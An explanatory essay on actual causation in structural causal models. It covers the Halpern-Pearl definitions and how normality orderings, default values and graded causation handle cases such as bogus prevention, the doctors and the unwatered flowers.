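# Adding normality orderings and default values to structural causal models

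## Structural equations and actual causation

Actual causation is the relation people report when they say that one particular event caused another, for example that a lightning strike caused last night's forest fire or that Paula's poison caused Victoria's death. It differs from a general causal law such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Courts need it to decide who is liable for a harm, and engineers need it to work out why a system failed. It has proved very hard to define. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2018) mentions hundreds of papers, in fields from law to physics, that propose or attack definitions.

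Since about 2000, many proposed definitions of actual causation have started from a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each one depends on others. The best known is the HP definition, named after the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) still ranks their work as the most influential account of actual causation. The HP definition gives the expected answer in many cases that earlier accounts got wrong. But people can make opposite judgments about what caused what in two stories with the same equations. To distinguish such stories, several authors have added information about what is normal, either by ordering possible worlds from more to less normal or by giving each variable a default value, the value it has when nothing special happens. Critics suspect that adding this information merely builds the desired answer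 into the model.

### Variables, equations and interventions

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, describes the standard example, a forest fire, with three variables: L for lightning, M for a lit match that an arsonist drops, and FF for the forest fire. Each is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. These variables are endogenous, meaning that the model has an equation for each. A fourth variable, U, is exogenous, meaning that its value comes from outside the model. U represents everything that determines whether lightning strikes (humidity, temperature) and whether the arsonist acts (her state of mind). It has four possible values of the form (i, j), and the equations for the first two variables are L = i and M = j. A context is a setting of the exogenous variables. In the context (1, 1), lightning strikes and the arsonist drops her match.

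The equation for FF depends on how dry the wood is. If it is dry enough for either source of fire to suffice, then FF = max(L, M). If it is so wet that a fire needs both, then FF = min(L, M).

| L | M | FF = max(L, M) | FF = min(L, M) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the context (1, 1), the bottom row describes what actually happens. This row is the same for both forests, which differ only in the rows describing what did not happen.

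A structural causal model 𝓜 has a signature and a set of functions. The signature lists the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables and the values that each can take. Each endogenous variable has one function, which determines its value from the values of all the other variables. Most of this literature keeps to acyclic models, in which the endogenous variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. Given a context, which assigns a value to each exogenous variable, the equations defined by these functions can be solved in that order and have exactly one solution.

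The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, so L and M determine the value of FF, but not the reverse. If a camper's cigarette starts the fire, L and M keep their values.

The equations are mainly used to represent interventions. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation alone. Suppose a ranger stops the arsonist in time. The equation for M becomes M = 0, whatever the value of U. The equation for FF then reduces to FF = L in the max version and to FF = 0 in the min version. Any independent process that overrides the variable's usual causes counts as an intervention, even if nobody intended it. The expression [M ← 0](FF = 1) means that FF would be 1 if an intervention set M to 0, and (𝓜, u) ⊨ φ means that φ holds in the model 𝓜 in context u. In the context (1, 1), the max version gives (𝓜, (1, 1)) ⊨ [M ←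 0](FF = 1), since the lightning burns the forest anyway, while the min version gives (𝓜, (1, 1)) ⊨ [M ← 0](FF = 0).

Halpern and Pearl argue in *Causes and Explanations* (2008, the posted text of a 2005 article) that defining causation with a causal model is not circular, because the model contains general causal knowledge and the definition concerns particular events. The model might include the fact that lightning can start forest fires, and the definition uses this to determine whether lightning started a particular fire. Philosophers disagree about what the model's equations represent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Pearl takes them to describe basic mechanisms, while Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward read them as sets of counterfactuals, one for each combination of values on the right-hand side. The definition of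 actual causation works the same way on either reading.

The modeler chooses the variables, and that choice affects what can count as a cause. Oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire in the model above, because the model has no variable for it. Someone studying fires on Mount Everest would add one, and oxygen might well then count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a strength because it moves the argument to which model represents the situation better, which people already argue about in and out of court. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once someone has picked suitable variables, there is an objective fact about which equations are correct, because one could in principle test them by intervening. Judgments of what is normal cannot be tested so straightforwardly.

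### The but-for test

Under the oldest counterfactual test, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened but for the event. The test goes back at least to David Hume in 1748, and lawyers still use it to decide liability for injuries. In a model, X = x is a but-for cause of φ in context u if X = x and φ both hold in u and [X ← x′]¬φ also holds there for some other value x′.

The but-for test works for the wet forest. Removing either the lightning or the match prevents the fire, so both are but-for causes. The test fails for the dry forest, where either one alone would have been enough. If we set only L or only M to 0, the forest still burns because of the other event. Neither event passes the test, even though the fire clearly had a cause. Philosophers call this symmetric overdetermination.

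The test also fails under preemption, where one potential cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later if she had not thrown.

A natural repair is to look for dependence that something else masks, but the definition must restrict what one may suppose away to reveal it. Without the match, the fire depends on the lightning, and without Billy's throw, the shattering depends on Suzy's. But if one supposes away Suzy's throw instead, the shattering depends on Billy's, which nobody wants to call a cause. Most of the difficulty lies in getting the restriction right.

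### The Halpern and Pearl definition

In the HP definition a candidate cause X = x gives the values of one or more endogenous variables, and the effect φ is any combination of such values built with "and", "or" and "not". Halpern and Pearl count X = x as an actual cause of φ in (𝓜, u) if three conditions hold:

- AC1. (𝓜, u) ⊨ X = x and (𝓜, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2. One can divide the endogenous variables into two sets Z and W, with X inside Z, and find settings x′ of X and w of W such that both of the following hold, where z* stands for the values that the variables in Z actually have in context u:
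  - (a) (𝓜, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
  - (b) (𝓜, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.
- AC3. X is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

By AC1, the cause and the effect both really happened.

AC2(a) is a modified but-for test. One changes the candidate cause and checks whether the effect vanishes, but may first set some other variables, W, to chosen values. Such a setting W = w is called a contingency, and it may be contrary to fact. The variables in Z make up the path along which the cause acts, and those in W are not on that path.

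AC2(b) limits that freedom. When the candidate cause X is set back to its actual value, the effect must occur under the whole contingency and under any part of it, even if any of the variables on the path are also returned to their actual values. The contingency should only reveal the influence of X, so it is not admissible if it disturbs by itself how the effect came about.

AC3 prunes. Without it, if dropping a match is a cause of the fire, then so is dropping a match and sneezing.

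In the max version with context (1, 1), L = 1 is an actual cause of FF = 1. AC1 holds because lightning struck and the forest burned. For AC2, Z contains L and FF, W contains only M, and the contingency is M = 0. AC2(a) holds because setting L to 0 then gives FF = max(0, 0) = 0. AC2(b) holds because, with L back at 1, the forest burns whether M is 0 or its actual value of 1, and holding FF at its actual value of 1 doesn't change this. AC3 holds because L = 1 is a single event, so no part of it can be removed. The same reasoning with L and M exchanged shows that the match is also an actual cause of the fire.

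The calculation for AC2(a) uses the world L = 0, M = 0, FF = 0, which Halpern and Hitchcock call the witness. In their usage, a world assigns a value to every endogenous variable, whether or not the values obey the equations. A witness is a world that satisfies AC2(a) and is reached by changing the candidate cause under an admissible contingency. (Elsewhere Halpern uses "witness" for the settings of X and W that lead to this world.) In the dry forest, the lightning and the match have the same witness. In the wet forest, the lightning needs no contingency, and its witness is L = 0, M = 1, FF = 0, where a match is dropped but no fire starts. The plain definition requires only that a witness exist. With a normality ordering, we can also ask how normal that world is.

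The rock-throwing case shows why AC2(b) allows variables to be reset to their actual values. A model with variables only for Suzy's throw (ST), Billy's throw (BT) and the shattering (BS) has the equation BS = max(ST, BT). This is the same structure as the dry forest model, so both throws come out as causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for the hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, SH = ST. Billy's rock hits the intact bottle, BH = 1, only if BT = 1 and SH = 0. The bottle shatters if either rock hits, BS = max(SH, BH). Under the contingency that Suzy does not throw, Billy's throw satisfies AC2(a), since the bottle survives if he does not throw either. But his rock did not actually hit the bottle, so AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter even when BH is held at 0. With ST = 0 and BH = 0, neither rock hits, so Billy's throw is not a cause. Suzy's throw passes under the contingency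 that Billy does not throw, because her rock hits whenever she throws it and one hit is enough to shatter the bottle.

Halpern and Pearl added the phrase "every subset W′ of W" in 2005. Their 2001 version required the effect to occur only under the complete contingency, and Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun: D = 1 if A = 1 and B = 1, or if C = 1. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. Under the contingency that B shoots and C does not, the death depends on A's loading, so the 2001 version counted A's loading as a cause of death even though B never fired. The 2005 version avoids this result by requiring that the prisoner also die when only C's shot is removed. B still does not shoot in that case, so the prisoner lives and AC2(b) fails.

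Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restricted the allowed contingencies much further. He observed that people defend the verdict on Suzy by pointing out that her rock actually hit the bottle and Billy's did not. The modified definition therefore lets one hold the variables in W only at their actual values w*. AC2(a) becomes (𝓜, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*]¬φ, and AC2(b) drops out because it now follows from the other conditions. Suzy's throw is a cause because the shattering depends on it when BH is held at 0, and holding variables at their actual values never makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw. The verdict on the dry forest changes. The match actually fell, so one can no longer set M to 0 when testing the lightning, and L = 1 alone is not a cause. Instead, L = 1 and M = 1 together are the cause, and each is only part of a cause. In the wet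 forest each is still a cause by itself, so the modified definition distinguishes the two forests, whereas the 2005 version gives the same causes for both.

All three versions remain in use. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, prefer the modified version because it is the simplest to state and the easiest to work with. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, apply each version to the diagrams engineers use to trace how component failures cause a system to fail, and the versions identify different causes. Halpern and Hitchcock add normality to the 2005 version, and "HP definition" without a date refers to that version. Halpern conceded in 2015 that he knew no way to argue convincingly that any definition is the right one. He thought the most one can do is show that a definition is useful, which in practice has largely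 meant checking its results on particular cases.

### Default, typical, normal

The proposals that go beyond the equations rely on three words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech but that Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish. A *default* is an assumption about what happens, or what is the case, when one has no further information. For example, someone told only that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A feature is *typical* of a kind if it is characteristic of that kind. Saying that flying is typical of birds therefore means more than that most birds fly.

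*Normal* can be descriptive or prescriptive. In the descriptive sense, it means frequent, at or near the statistical average. In the prescriptive sense, it means as things ought to be, and the standard may come from morality, the law, a company's rule that absent employees need a doctor's note, or the way a heart or a car engine is supposed to work. A stalled engine falls short of such a standard, even though stalling is not a moral failing.

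The two senses can differ, since a rule can remain a rule even if most people break it. Halpern and Hitchcock think that people nonetheless infer one from the other and use each as a rough substitute for the other. Their example is the schools that, less than a century ago, forced left-handed children to write with the right hand. Going from "most people do it this way" to "this is how it should be done" is a fallacy, and an easy one to commit. Halpern and Hitchcock let one ordering of worlds represent whichever considerations are relevant, without trying to settle which sense ought to govern causal judgment. That makes the framework flexible, but it also invites the complaint that one can adjust the ordering until it gives the right verdict.

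In their formal work they stipulate, somewhat arbitrarily by their own account, that "default" and "typical" apply to the values of single variables and to the way one variable depends on another, and that "normal" applies to whole worlds. In the forest fire example, the default value of M is presumably 0, since people seldom drop lit matches in forests and ought not to. The value 1 is then deviant, and a world in which M = 1 is to that extent less normal than one that differs only in having M = 0.

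### Isomorphic models

The HP definition uses none of this information. Its conditions involve only the variables, their actual values, and the values that the equations yield under interventions. Consistently renaming the variables, or swapping the labels 0 and 1 on a variable, therefore doesn't affect whether each condition holds. Two models that match after such relabeling are isomorphic, and a definition based only on equations and actual values must give them matching verdicts.

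The match must cover the whole model, including intermediate variables. Caltais and colleagues analyze a canal lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish. It fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to raise the alert. This equation has the same form as the prisoner's. Suppose the electricity and the public have failed but the operator has not. Under the 2001 definition, the public's failure is a cause if the lock depends directly on the three failures in the model, but not if the model also has a variable for the missing alert. The lock fails under the same conditions in both models, but the models are not isomorphic, so a definition can treat them differently.

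Truly isomorphic models allow no such freedom. On an uneventful day in the wet forest, there is no lightning, no match and no fire. Swapping 0 and 1 on all three variables turns FF = min(L, M) into FF = max(L, M) and sets every variable to 1, which gives the model of the dry forest on the night it burned. Since the HP definition makes the lightning a cause of that fire, it must also make the absence of lightning a cause of the absence of fire in the wet forest on every uneventful day.

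Some people will accept that. Fewer accept the corresponding verdict on a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The usual model of this case has the same equations as the dry forest model, so if the match is a cause of the fire, the antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival. Halpern and Hitchcock stress that the difficulty arises for any account that relies solely on the pattern of counterfactual dependence, not just the HP definition. One can answer it by adding an ingredient to the models, or by arguing that one of the two models leaves out something important about its story. Halpern and Pearl had already taken a step toward the first answer in 2005, when the final version of their definition let the modeler exclude contingencies that are too far-fetched. Halpern objected in 2008 that it is often unclear what makes one contingency more far-fetched than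 another, and that no list of far-fetched contingencies could work if it ignored the actual situation.

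## An antidote without a poison: ordering worlds by normality

Assassin has a lethal poison but decides at the last minute not to put it in Victim's coffee. Bodyguard puts in an antidote that would have neutralized the poison. Victim drinks the coffee and survives. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, adapted this story from an example by Eric Hiddleston, and philosophers now call it a case of bogus prevention. Halpern expects most people to deny that the antidote caused Victim to survive, but it is a cause under the HP definition.

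### The same equations as the fire

Let A be 1 if Assassin poisons the coffee, B be 1 if Bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS be 1 if Victim survives. Victim survives if the coffee contains no poison or does contain the antidote:

VS = max(1 − A, B)

In the actual world, A = 0, B = 1 and VS = 1. This is the dry forest model with different labels. If we replace A with N = 1 − A, which is 1 when there is no poison, the equation becomes VS = max(N, B), which has the same form as FF = max(L, M). N, B and VS are all 1, as L, M and FF were on the night of the fire.

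The argument that the match is a cause therefore applies here step by step. The contingency is that Assassin does poison the coffee, A = 1. Victim then dies without the antidote, which satisfies AC2(a), and survives with it whether or not there is poison, which satisfies AC2(b). The witness is the world A = 1, B = 0, VS = 0. No other combination of poison and antidote kills Victim, so any argument that either act caused the survival must use this world as its witness.

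Billy's throw failed AC2(b) because his rock never hit the bottle. The coffee model has no variable between the antidote and survival that could rule out the antidote in the same way, though some philosophers would add one.

### Ranking the worlds

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller observed in 1986 that when people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change something exceptional that came before it rather than something routine. Halpern illustrates this with a commuter who typically leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6. One day unusually bad traffic delays him until 6:10. Leaving at 5:20 would also have helped, but people blame the traffic rather than his decision to leave at 5:30.

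Halpern built this observation into the HP definition using a ranking function κ, a tool that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had developed to represent beliefs. The function assigns each world a rank, either a natural number or infinity, and less normal worlds get higher ranks. In 2008, Halpern described the ranks as degrees of unlikelihood. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), a chapter he wrote with Hitchcock, uses the same ranks but calls the worlds more or less "normal" or "typical", which allows the ranks to reflect moral and legal norms too. Under a ranking, the default statement "if p, then typically q" is true when q holds in all the lowest-ranked worlds where p holds.

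A structural causal model together with a ranking function is an extended causal model, (S, F, κ), where S is the signature and F the set of equations. Write s_u for the actual world, the one that the equations produce in context u. Halpern leaves the rest of the HP definition alone and adds one clause to AC2(a). There must be a world s such that

X = x′ and W = w hold in s, and κ(s) ≤ κ(s_u).

The changed cause and the contingency must therefore describe a situation that is no less normal than what actually happened.

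This is enough to separate some isomorphic models, such as those of the dry and wet forests, whose rankings do not match. Suppose that lightning and dropped matches are both atypical, and let a world's rank be the number of them that occur. On the night of the fire in the dry forest, the actual world has rank 2. The witness has neither lightning nor a match, so its rank is 0, and both events remain causes. On an uneventful day in the wet forest, the actual world has rank 0. The absence of fire depends on the absence of lightning only if someone drops a match, so the witness is a world with lightning, a match and a fire. Its rank is 2, so the absence of lightning no longer counts as a cause.

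Halpern first considered requiring a witness to have a strictly lower rank than the actual world, but gave that up because of examples like elections. Suppose that a candidate wins by six votes to five. If any one of her six supporters had voted the other way, she would have lost, so each of the six votes is a but-for cause of her victory. But if all ways of voting are equally normal, no witness has a lower rank than the actual world, so none of the votes would count as a cause under the strict rule. Halpern therefore also allows witnesses with the same rank as the actual world.

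### A tie on the suggested ranks

Halpern supposes that people typically add neither poison nor antidote to the coffee. He gives rank 0 to worlds with neither substance, rank 1 to worlds with one, and rank 2 to worlds with both.

| Poison (A) | Antidote (B) | Victim survives (VS) | Rank | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | actual world |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | witness |
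| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |

He concludes that the antidote is not a cause, because the world in which Assassin poisons the coffee is less normal than the actual world, but his own ranks make the two worlds equally normal. The witness contains poison, which raises its rank by one, and lacks the antidote, which lowers it by one, so both worlds have rank 1. Since the clause allows ties, the antidote still counts as a cause.

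The slip persists in later work. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* repeats both the ranks and the conclusion. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, also accepts the conclusion, though the thesis otherwise attacks the approach.

A strict rule would exclude the antidote, but it would also change the verdict on the six voters. Another option is to change the ranks, for example by giving rank 2 to poison alone and rank 3 to poison with antidote. The witness would then have a higher rank than the actual world, and the antidote would not count as a cause, as Halpern intended. But the modeler would have to judge an unopposed poisoning less normal than a pointless antidote, and Halpern and Hitchcock say that such an ordering does not seem very natural. A ranking function still forces the modeler to choose how the two compare, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

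### Worlds that cannot be compared

Halpern and Hitchcock therefore replace the ranking function with a partial preorder, written ⪰, where s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′. The preorder is reflexive (every world is at least as normal as itself) and transitive (if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″). If s ⪰ s′ holds but s′ ⪰ s does not, then s is strictly more normal than s′ (s ≻ s′). If both hold, the two worlds are equally normal (s ≡ s′). If neither holds, they are incomparable.

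Someone who calls two worlds incomparable declines to say either that one is more normal than the other or that they are equally normal. Halpern and Hitchcock think this is reasonable when several kinds of norm apply, or when the worlds differ in what different people do. Every ranking function yields a partial preorder, but never one with incomparable worlds.

An extended causal model is now (S, F, ⪰), and the new clause in AC2(a) applies to the witness itself:

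s_{X = x′, W = w, u} ⪰ s_u

The left-hand side is the world that results in context u from setting X to x′ and W to w. (The 2008 clause was slightly weaker, since it asked only for some sufficiently normal world with those settings. For the coffee this makes no difference, because the ranks depend only on the poison and the antidote.)

Halpern and Hitchcock offer a rough guideline for using typical values to rank worlds by normality. World s is more normal than world s′ if some variables take more typical values in s than in s′ and none takes a less typical value. If each world has the more typical value for some variable, the two are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to rank one departure from typical values above the other. Halpern and Hitchcock also assume that variables typically depend on one another as the equations describe, so the ordinary consequences of typical events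 are typical too.

In the coffee story, the typical values of A and B are both 0. The actual world has the more typical value for the poison, and the witness has the more typical value for the antidote, so the two worlds are incomparable. The witness is therefore not at least as normal as the actual world, and the antidote is not a cause. The six voters are still causes, because no vote is more typical than another and the modeler can treat the worlds as tied. The verdict on the antidote depends on its two worlds being incomparable rather than tied, so a modeler who judges an unneeded antidote and a poisoning to be equally abnormal must still call the antidote a cause.

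The equations alone, without the ordering, determine which counterfactuals are true. They imply, for example, that Victim would have died if Assassin had poisoned the coffee and Bodyguard had done nothing. Peter Menzies and Franz Huber have proposed accounts in which normality helps to decide the counterfactuals themselves, but Halpern and Hitchcock let the ordering affect only judgments of actual causation. The drawback, which Hitchcock (2021) points out in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, is that actual causation then depends on more than the objective content of a causal model.

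The ordering also has a drawback within the example, because Assassin's restraint, A = 0, has the same witness as the antidote and so is no longer a cause either. Halpern and Hitchcock do not find this especially counterintuitive. Their view is easier to accept because the restraint was never a but-for cause, since with the antidote in the coffee Victim would have survived a poisoning. But the two acts combined, A = 0 and B = 1, also have the same witness, so the combination is not a cause either. In this model, then, nothing that Assassin or Bodyguard did caused Victim to survive. That may be right for someone who drank unpoisoned coffee, but it is harder to accept for anyone who thinks Victim is alive because Assassin decided against the poisoning.

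### If assassins typically poison

Some readers objected that poisoning a drink is not atypical for an assassin. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that it is still morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's perspective, and that both facts tend to make it atypical. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), also by Halpern, gives the same reply. This fairly describes how people think about murder. But accepting it means choosing whose habits count and which standard applies, and the verdict on the antidote can depend on that choice.

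Suppose the modeler sides with the objectors, so that poisoning is typical and adding an antidote is not. The witness, with poison and no antidote, then has the typical value for both variables, while the actual world has the atypical value for both. Victim's death does not make the witness less normal, because it is the ordinary consequence of a typical poisoning. The witness is therefore strictly more normal than the actual world, and the antidote is a cause of Victim's survival even though nobody poisoned the coffee.

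There are four ways to decide what is typical here. The table gives the results for the partial preorder and for a ranking function that counts the atypical values of A and B.

| Poisoning | Adding an antidote | Witness compared with actual world | Cause under the partial preorder? | Ranks of witness and actual world | Cause under the ranks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| atypical | atypical | incomparable | no | 1 and 1 | yes |
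| atypical | typical | less normal | no | 2 and 0 | no |
| typical | typical | incomparable | no | 1 and 1 | yes |
| typical | atypical | more normal | yes | 0 and 2 | yes |

The partial preorder gives the expected answer in three of the four rows, while the ranks give it in only one. The bottom row is a problem for both. The natural reason to deny that the antidote saved Victim is that it had nothing to counteract, which is true however often assassins poison people. If that is the reason, the normality ordering gives the right verdict in the other rows without capturing why it is right.

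The bottom row also shows how much freedom the modeler has. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* concedes that one can make any causal claim false by choosing an ordering on which the actual world is more normal than every possible witness. This freedom is limited because the new clause adds a requirement to AC2(a). It can stop a single event from counting as a cause, but it cannot make a single event a cause if that event failed the plain HP definition. The antidote counts as a cause in the bottom row only because it already did under the plain definition.

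### When the unwanted cause has a normal witness

The clause excludes abnormal witnesses, so it cannot rule out a wrong candidate that has a very normal one. The other main example in Halpern's 2008 paper has this problem. Billy is in the hospital with a mild illness on Monday. Doctor 1, who is responsible for him, forgets to treat him, and on Tuesday he is still sick. Any of the 99 other doctors in the hospital could also have treated him. Of the doctors' omissions, only Doctor 1's should count as a cause.

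This example was behind Halpern's objection to a fixed list of far-fetched contingencies. It would be perfectly reasonable to suppose that doctor 2 treats Billy if doctor 2 were responsible for him, but not when doctor 1 is. Halpern proposes these ranks instead:

- 0 if no doctor is responsible for Billy and none treats him
- 1 if exactly one doctor is responsible for him and that doctor treats him
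- 2 if exactly one doctor is responsible for him and nobody treats him
- 3 if exactly one doctor is responsible for him and a different doctor treats him

The actual world has rank 2. If doctor 1 treats Billy, the rank falls to 1, so doctor 1's omission is a cause. If doctor 2 treats him while doctor 1 remains responsible, the rank rises to 3, and Halpern concludes that the omissions of the other doctors are not causes.

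But the 2005 definition also permits a contingency in which doctor 2 is responsible for Billy and doctor 1 is not. If doctor 2 treats Billy, Billy recovers, and this world has rank 1. If doctor 2 does not, Billy stays sick, whichever parts of the contingency we keep, so AC2(b) holds too. Doctor 2's omission is therefore a cause, and so are the omissions of the other 98 doctors. The partial preorder in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* does not change this, since it also makes the world where doctor 2 is responsible and treats Billy more normal than the actual one. To get the verdict Halpern wants, we have to hold the duty roster fixed, for instance by making it part of the context.

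Nappo offers a case in which the judgments about normality seem clear in advance. Suzy throws a ball to Billy across a field on a Sunday morning. Engineers have put up a transparent partition that would stop the ball, but Billy's dog makes a fantastic leap and catches it first. Nappo is unsure how firmly to credit the dog, but fairly certain that the partition did not keep the ball from Billy. A model with variables only for the catch, the partition and whether Billy fails to receive the ball has the same equations as the dry forest. It also has the same kind of normality ordering, since transparent partitions and leaping dogs are both unusual. The witness is an ordinary Sunday on which Billy gets the ball. It satisfies the clause, so the partition counts as a cause.

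Nappo argues that the partition remains a cause even if one adds variables for the ball being in the dog's mouth and for the ball hitting the partition, but this overlooks part of AC2(b). The ball never hit the partition, so the variable for that hit has the actual value 0. Under the contingency that the dog does not catch the ball, AC2(b) requires that Billy still not receive it when one holds that variable at 0. But a ball that neither the dog nor the partition stops will reach Billy. The partition is therefore not a cause in the richer model, just as Billy's throw is not a cause in the model with variables for the hits, and the HP definition gives this result without a normality ordering.

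## Flowers nobody watered: grading causes and choosing the ordering

While a homeowner is on vacation during hot, dry weather, her next-door neighbor does not water her flowers, and they die. In the poisoned coffee example, people judge two stories differently even though the equations match. In this example, philosophers agree on every fact of a single story but disagree about what caused the flowers to die. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of disagreement. They propose that the two sides accept the same equations but use different normality orderings.

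Let H be 1 if the weather is hot and 0 if it is cool, W be 1 if the neighbor waters the flowers, and D be 1 if they die:

D = H × (1 − W)

| H | W | D | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | actual world |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | witness for the weather |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | witness for the neighbor's omission |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | |

Cool weather would have saved the flowers, and so would watering. H = 1 and W = 0 are therefore both but-for causes. Neither needs a contingency, and each has exactly one witness. The model is the same as the wet forest model except for the labels, so the plain HP definition cannot rank the weather above the neighbor as a cause.

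### Grading causes by their best witness

So far the ordering has worked as a threshold, where a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ordering to compare the causes that pass. A cause can have many witnesses, because different contingencies can reveal the same dependence. A witness s is a *best witness* for X = x being a cause of φ if no other witness s′ satisfies s′ ≻ s. One cause is then better than another if its best witness is more normal.

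This makes causation graded, so one event can be more of a cause than another. Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to be more willing to call something a cause when its best witness is more normal than the best witnesses of the other candidates. On this view, when people single out one of many causes as "the" cause, they are picking the highest-graded one.

If the normality ordering is partial, the grading of causes can be partial too. When the best witnesses for two causes are incomparable, neither cause is better than the other, and they are not equally good either. The comparison is simple in the flowers example because each candidate cause has only one witness.

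### Four positions on omissions

Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish four positions on whether omissions can be causes and describe an ordering for each. Each triple below gives the values of H, W and D, so (1, 0, 1) is the actual world.

| Omissions are | Defended by | Ordering | Is the neighbor's omission a cause? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| never causes | Helen Beebee, Michael Moore | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0) | no |
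| always causes | David Lewis, Jonathan Schaffer | (0, 0, 0) ≡ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | yes, as good a cause as the weather |
| secondary causes | Phil Dowe, Ned Hall | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | yes, but a worse cause than the weather |
| causes if they break a norm | Sarah McGrath | (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) only if she was supposed to water | only if she was supposed to water |

The ordering for Beebee and Moore comes from treating absences as always typical, which makes 0 the typical value of both H and W. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that it is not always clear what counts as an absence. An action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath could be described as doing something or as merely not breathing. The ordering also changes the reason for the verdict. Moore denies that omissions are causes because he thinks only events, meaning changes in the state of something,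 can be causes. His reason doesn't depend on whether watering the flowers would have been unusual.

Treating all omissions as full causes creates a well-known problem. The neighbor next door counts as a cause of the flowers' death, but so does everyone else on the street who could have watered them but was never asked to.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that Lewis and Schaffer could also keep the ordering of Dowe and Hall, but with a much smaller gap in normality between the two witnesses. However, a partial preorder can only show that one world is more normal than another, not by how much, so only the tie in the table distinguishes the two positions. The numerical ranks in Halpern's earlier proposal could have represented the size of the gap.

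On McGrath's view, whether the neighbor's omission is a cause depends on what she was supposed to do. Suppose she promised to water the flowers, or the two households have a standing agreement, or she saw the flowers wilting, knew how much the homeowner loved them, and could easily have watered them. In each case, the world where she waters them is at least as normal as the actual one, so her omission is a cause. It is not a cause if she had no such obligation and nobody could have expected her to help, perhaps because she was also out of town.

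### Broken promises and kept ones

McGrath's position is the only one of the four that distinguishes between neighbors. Suppose two neighbors could have watered the flowers, but only one had promised to. A world where the one who promised waters them is more normal than the actual world, while a world where the other waters them is less normal, so only the broken promise is a cause.

Halpern's ranks for the hospital with 100 doctors are meant to work in the same way, but as we saw, they clear the 99 doctors who were not responsible for Billy only if we hold the duty roster fixed.

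But Halpern also wants to say that when doctor 1 does treat Billy, the treatment causes his recovery. The actual world then has rank 1. The obvious witness, in which doctor 1 is responsible for Billy but doesn't treat him, has rank 2, so it doesn't meet the threshold. Halpern instead uses the world in which no doctor is responsible for Billy and none treats him, which has rank 0 but changes the roster. We can't get both of his verdicts whether we let the roster vary or hold it fixed. If it varies, the 99 other doctors become causes of Billy's illness, and if it is fixed, doctor 1's treatment is not a cause of his recovery.

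The same difficulty arises in the flowers example, which has no roster. Suppose the neighbor promised to water the flowers and did, so that they survived the heat. The only witness for her watering being a cause is (1, 0, 1), the world where she breaks her promise and the flowers die. That world is less normal than the actual one, so the threshold implies that her watering did not cause the flowers to survive. A referee for Halpern and Hitchcock worried about this kind of case, a typical event whose absence would be atypical. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that ordinary causal judgment is selective. But selection requires a competing cause, and there is none here, since the hot weather didn't help the flowers survive.

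*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern 2014) describes one solution, which is to keep the grades and drop the threshold. Everything that is a cause under the plain definition remains one, no matter how abnormal its witness is, and the ordering only determines how good a cause it is. The neighbor's watering is then the best cause of the flowers' survival, because it is the only cause in the model.

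An example from the same paper supports dropping the threshold more strongly than Halpern suggests. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood imagined Jack and Jill, who live in an overwhelmingly Republican district and don't vote. Jack is a Republican who knew his vote would make no difference, and Jill is a Democrat disgusted by the process. Under the plain definition, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory, because if enough Republicans had switched sides, one more Democratic vote would have changed the result.

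Halpern says that with the threshold, only Jill's abstention is a cause, because a Democratic vote would be normal for her and highly abnormal for Jack. But Jill's witness also includes many Republicans voting for the Democrat. If that is abnormal in such a district, her witness isn't at least as normal as the actual world, and the threshold excludes her abstention too. Grading still ranks Jill's abstention as a better cause than Jack's, because both witnesses include the same Republican defections and differ only in what Jack and Jill do.

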